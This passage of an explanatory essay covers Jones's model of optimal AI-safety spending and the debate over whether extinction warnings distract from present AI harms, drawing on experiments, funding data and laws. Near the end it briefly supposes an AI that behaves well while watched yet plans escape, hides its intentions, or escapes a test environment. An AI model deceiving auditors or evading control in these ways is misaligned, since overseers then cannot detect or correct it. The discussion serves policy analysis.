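Money spent on safety leaves less for consumption, and each further dollar given up hurts more than the last. Jones finds that another dollar of safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption when safety spending reaches 15.8% of GDP a year. Over the decade, the country would spend about 1.6 years' GDP and reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

He then changes one assumption at a time:

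| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable part | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
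| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| She also cares about a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

More effective spending lowers the best amount from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is then enough to remove most of the removable risk.

All these results are above 5%, but each comes from changing only one assumption. Jones also ran ten million simulations in which he drew the main inputs at random, with the risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

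With his other assumptions unchanged, Jones's formula gives zero spending once the risk falls below about 0.24%. The 0.1% risk in the example based on Chappell's argument is below that threshold, and so is the sceptics' median of 0.12% for the whole period to 2100. A selfish person who agreed with the sceptics would therefore spend nothing, while one who accepted a 1% risk would spend nearly a sixth of the economy's output.

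The model's least certain input is how much the money would reduce the risk. People have at least surveyed experts about the size of the risk, but nobody has measured how much a billion dollars would change the chance of extinction. Spending 15.8% of American GDP would take more than $4 trillion a year, far more than the few existing researchers could use well. The first billion would probably do much more good than the thousandth, so the model supports a spending increase more strongly than it supports any exact amount. An article in DT Next gives a spending figure that is 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified.

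Jones assumes here that people will develop AI in any case. In a companion model, whose results he summarised in slides for a November talk (Jones 2025), he asks whether they should, if AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone. Under one common assumption about how people value extra consumption, they would accept a 33% risk. If extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer, they would accept 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, even these more cautious people would accept about 25%, because they might otherwise die of cancer or heart disease. Delaying AI could therefore also lead to deaths, if safe AI would have cured those diseases.

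In Jones's spending model, a more distant danger justifies less spending mainly because people alive today have fewer years of life to lose. His typical American stands to lose 30 years if the danger is 10 years away, and 20 years if it is 20 years away. Extending the formula gives about 5% of GDP a year for a danger 30 years away and nothing for one 40 years away, because she would be dead by then. A real country also has children who would still be alive, so its spending wouldn't stop so abruptly. But if the machine is a century away, nearly everyone it could harm has yet to be born, and the case for spending anything now depends on how much weight people give to them.

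## Does attention to a distant danger take away from present harms?

AI already harms people we can name. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams and held him for about 30 hours because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Employers use other software to screen applicants and monitor staff. Many critics think warnings about future machines draw attention, money and political will away from the people AI is harming now.

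### The case that it does

Some of the best-known critics were studying these harms before ChatGPT existed. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major wrote the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which warned that language models copy the prejudices in their training text and mislead readers into imagining a mind behind the words. The Future of Life Institute cited the paper in its March 2023 pause letter, and the four replied in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded.

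They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, synthetic media was spreading, and power was concentrating in a few hands. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" misdirects blame. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", they wrote. Mitchell spoke more personally about present harms in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

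The four blamed longtermism, which AlgorithmWatch's *AGI and longtermist abstractions* defines as the idea that our effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Some of the people who issue warnings hold this view, but others are worried about people already alive.

Critics also point to the companies' interests. An article in The Wire argues that companies sacrifice far less by warning of a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harms they already cause others. For example, a company would have to spend money this year to correct a biased hiring program, but it can give a speech about the machines of 2045 for almost nothing. O'Sullivan (2025) writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that today's tech "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

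*AI's False Gods* (2025), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gives the fullest version of the argument. The group argues that the promise of AGI is now used to override other concerns in debates about everything else. For example, Eric Schmidt dismissed the climate costs of data centres on the grounds that people won't organise themselves to solve climate change, so AGI is the best hope. The group thinks warnings of extinction have a similar effect, because they make flawed products seem all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China. In its view, they also reduce the policy debate to whether AI should go faster or slower, which leaves no obvious place for nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, or parents who object to facial recognition in schools.

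Nature's editors made much the same case in June 2023, urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. They argued that such talk feeds a race between nations and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their conclusion: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Warnings about AI in 2026 revived the argument. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Gebru was still making her case that year, according to NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *Press* page reports that Heidy Khlaaf, its chief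 AI scientist, separated real concerns about AI safety from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and recommended established methods of risk assessment.

### Does the argument hold together?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct what they call the Distraction Argument roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets tech executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, helps companies turn the discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus on future AI.
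2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

They doubt most of the first premise. Executives are prominent, but they had wealth and influence before anyone asked them about extinction. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their own products, usually by playing down the dangers. Frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened voters may demand more of it. Companies also respond to present harms. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

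The Gemini example is weaker than it looks. Those pictures publicly embarrassed Google within days, but a woman whose job application a program rejects may never find out that a program was involved. Companies respond to bad publicity, and critics complain that less visible harms don't get any. Critics also don't need to show all four effects in the first premise. If politicians neglected present harms because they were busy with future ones, that alone would be a distraction.

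Swoboda and colleagues concede that talk of a distant danger could distract from present harms when it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist, and explicitly plays down those harms. Warnings about brain-like machines always concern systems that don't exist, so the risk of distraction depends largely on whether the people giving them also play down present harms.

### An experiment with headlines

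The best direct test is in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

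Participants fell into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

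Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The ratings covered whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. If existential headlines distract people, those who read them should give immediate harms lower ratings. These are the effects of the existential headlines:

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
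| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
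| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines made no difference. The adjusted p-values account for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. In Study 1 they also made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction. The strongest evidence for the critics is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. But Study 3 found no drop, and it had more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of one. The plausible range for Study 3, estimated from its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distracting effect remains possible, but one as large as Study 2 suggested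 is unlikely.

In every group of Study 3, people thought AI more capable of immediate harm than of existential harm, and thought immediate harm more likely. This fits other work on public opinion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, extinction held the public's attention less well than these nearer concerns, at least until the events of 2026.

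The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments can't support so strong a conclusion, because participants could give every danger the highest rating, whereas a senator with one hearing left before the recess has to choose. Participants also answered right after reading five headlines, while the critics are concerned about how years of coverage influence editors, donors and legislators. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

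### What happened to money, coverage and laws?

Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the safety camp, looked for signs that the wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023 had crowded out work on present harms. Grants to organisations doing that work had grown. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising its yearly support from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

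Internet searches for most of the leading critics and for topics such as algorithmic bias also held steady or increased. In Grunewald's statistical model, interest in existential risk did appear to slightly reduce interest in copyright, but the model assumed that no hidden factor was driving both.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) thinks these figures point clearly to a net gain for work on present harms in 2023, though they can't show what caused it. ChatGPT had raised interest in everything about AI, and without the extinction warnings the critics might have gained still more. Häggström also describes an experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first read about AI safety were more supportive of action on problems such as bias. He considers neither study conclusive.

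The critics have better evidence about who gets listened to. In September 2026 a junior researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and the news media covered it heavily. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists hardly examined the basis for his claims. It quotes Bender as saying that reporters believe industry insiders too readily and put critics in a "sceptics box". A newspaper can increase its coverage of AI and still give most of the extra space to people from the companies.

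Laws are the most important test, and recent ones address both present and distant dangers. In May 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. That September, California required the developers of the largest models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. About two weeks later it required the makers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. The European Union's AI Act has banned some present uses, such as social scoring, since February 2025, and since August 2025 it has required the makers of the most powerful general models to assess large-scale risks.

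Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as evidence that politicians can attend to both present harms and more extreme dangers. The order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as those dangers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, ending both sets of protections.

Governor Newsom's decisions in California are more informative. In 2024, the year he vetoed a catastrophic-risk bill, he signed bills on deepfakes. In 2025 he signed a catastrophic-risk law but vetoed a bill to stop employers from relying entirely on software to discipline or fire people. He gave similar reasons for both vetoes, including the burden on business, though a critic could call the second a case of distraction. The European Commission also cited the burden on companies, as well as missing technical standards, when it proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's rules for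 high-risk uses such as hiring software. The cost of compliance seems to hold back protections against present and future harms more often than competition between the two does.

By late 2026, some politicians were explicitly ranking the dangers. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari saying Congress's top priority must be to rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Congress can have only one top priority, so the critics' worry isn't absurd. Yet in October, at an assembly in New York that AI Now co-hosted, Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres. Opposition to a present harm was gaining powerful support at the same time as the warnings of extinction.

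### Why the evidence hasn't settled the quarrel

Researchers who study present harms usually call their field AI ethics, and those who study loss of control call theirs AI safety. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who sympathises more with the safety side, found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention.

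He points out that attention to one field can either draw attention away from a neighbouring field or increase interest in both. The two sides could also look at the same events and disagree about which has happened. Suppose the press publishes 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, of which 80 are about present harms. A year later it publishes 200, of which 110 are about present harms. Coverage of present harms has risen by more than a third, but its share has fallen from 80% to 55%. Someone who has to compete for the front page would therefore notice a distraction that someone counting articles would miss.

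Steven Byrnes thinks the distraction argument makes little sense taken literally, since nobody says that complaints about police incompetence distract from police corruption. He suspects the dispute is really about status. If governments act on extinction risk, they imply that the people who warned of it were right, which gives those people more influence over every other question about AI and leaves less for the people who dismissed the risk and for their causes.

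One critic answered Byrnes by changing his example to reformers who want to expose police corruption but find the newspapers full of stories about demons possessing police officers. The reformers would call these stories a distraction because they don't believe in demons. Gebru and Bender see extinction warnings similarly, so they can reasonably object without caring about anyone's status.

This is a better explanation of the quarrel, and it shows why measurements of attention haven't ended it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at zero will regard work on it as wasted even if work on bias has never been better funded, while someone who puts it at 10% will want the work done even if it takes some money from other causes. Häggström reaches a similar conclusion and argues that critics should explain why they think the risk is negligible. He also speculates about their psychology, which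 is less useful because people can have poor motives for a correct opinion.

The objection applies most to public campaigns about brain-like machines and least to the research Byrnes wants, which needs grants and laboratories but not legislators' time or front-page news coverage.

### Remedies that could serve both

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that dividing people into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, because the two sets of problems are connected in many ways. Häggström would now drop the labels too, since many experts expect the "long-term" danger within years. Brauner and Chan wrote in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction.

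To check whether a hiring program treats women fairly, for example, an outside auditor needs records of how the company trained it, permission to test it, and the power to delay its release if it fails. An auditor looking for signs that a system deceives its makers would need the same access and power. The DAIR statement called for much of this in 2023, including laws that require builders to document their training data and hold them accountable for what their systems produce.

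The tests would be different. An auditor looking for bias can compare error rates for men and women, but a machine that knew it was being watched could pass that test and still be planning to escape. Auditors would also have to regularly retest a machine that kept learning. If governments had already built an inspection system for hiring programs, they would have trained staff and legal powers to start from, but they would still need a method for detecting a scheming machine.

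Incident reporting could more easily help with both present harms and distant dangers. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes because small failures often reveal the cause of larger ones. A shared register for AI might include a wrongful arrest, a chatbot that encouraged a suicide, and an agent that escaped its test environment. Investigators could then see whether a company had ignored earlier warnings. The register would be less helpful against a machine that hid its intentions, because there would be few incidents to report.

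In "Two types of AI existential risk" (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, AI gradually weakens a society's economy, politics and security, and these problems make one another worse. Eventually a shock the society would once have survived causes it to collapse permanently. If she is right, some work against disinformation or concentrated power is also work against existential risk, so people who focus on present harms and people who focus on distant dangers have less to disagree about.

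The difficult part of her argument is the permanent collapse. Countries have recovered from wars, depressions and decades of dictatorship, so serious harms can accumulate without threatening humanity's whole future. But the damage could matter even if it never caused a collapse on its own. People who no longer trusted their courts, newspapers or elections would find it harder to agree that a machine was dangerous, and harder still to make its owner switch it off.

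### Where people still have to choose

A researcher who spends five years on the motives of a brain-like machine can't spend those years on facial recognition, and a donor can't give the same dollar to both causes. In a technical example from Swoboda and colleagues, someone worried about today's models may want developers to remove prejudice and abuse from the training data, while someone worried about extinction may consider that ineffective. The right division of time and money depends on how likely each harm is and how much an extra dollar would achieve.

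Concentrated power is a harder problem, because a safeguard against one danger can make the other worse. If governments licensed only a few companies to build the most capable systems, they would have fewer laboratories to watch, but they would also be protecting the companies whose power already worries Gebru and AI Now. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, whose usual dangers include inequality.

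Openness involves the same kind of choice. Outside researchers can find bias and false claims more easily when a company publishes its model and explains how it works. But if someone published the cortex's learning algorithm, and Byrnes is right that one gaming card could run it, nobody could undo the release. Requiring companies to publish hiring software while letting developers keep new learning algorithms secret would avoid some of this conflict. Regulators would still need a way to check that a company claiming secrecy for safety reasons wasn't hiding an ordinary defect.
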